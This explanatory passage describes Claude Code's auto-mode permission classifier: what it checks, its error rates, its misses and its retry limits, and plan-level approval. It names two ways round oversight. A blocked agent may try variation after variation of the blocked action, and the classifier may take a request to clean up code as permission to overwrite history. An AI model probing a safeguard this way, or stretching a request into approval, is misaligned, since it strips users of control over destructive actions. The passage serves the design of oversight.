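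Approving actions by category reduces how often an agent has to stop and ask the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval. A classifier checks everything else against rules for categories such as irreversible deletion, sending data externally and bypassing a review. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision.

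In an earlier test, this system mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones from real sessions, though the 17% figure is based on only 52 cases. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions that need checking, five of them dangerous. At those rates, the classifier would block about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones. About half the actions a person reviewed would then be dangerous, compared with one in 200 if the person had to approve all 1,000. Most people approving all 1,000 would stop reading the requests before they reached a dangerous one.

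One in five dangerous actions would still get through. Anthropic found that in most misses the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved, for example by taking a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite its history. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A blocked agent could also start a new loop by trying one variation of the blocked action after another. Claude Code sends the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns the decision to the person, or ends the process if nobody is available. This limit prevents endless retries, but it may leave an overnight task half finished.

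People pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. An email agent could show one list of the 200 messages it wants to delete, grouped by sender, which is what Yue had asked for. The program around the model would have to keep the delete command locked until she approved the list.
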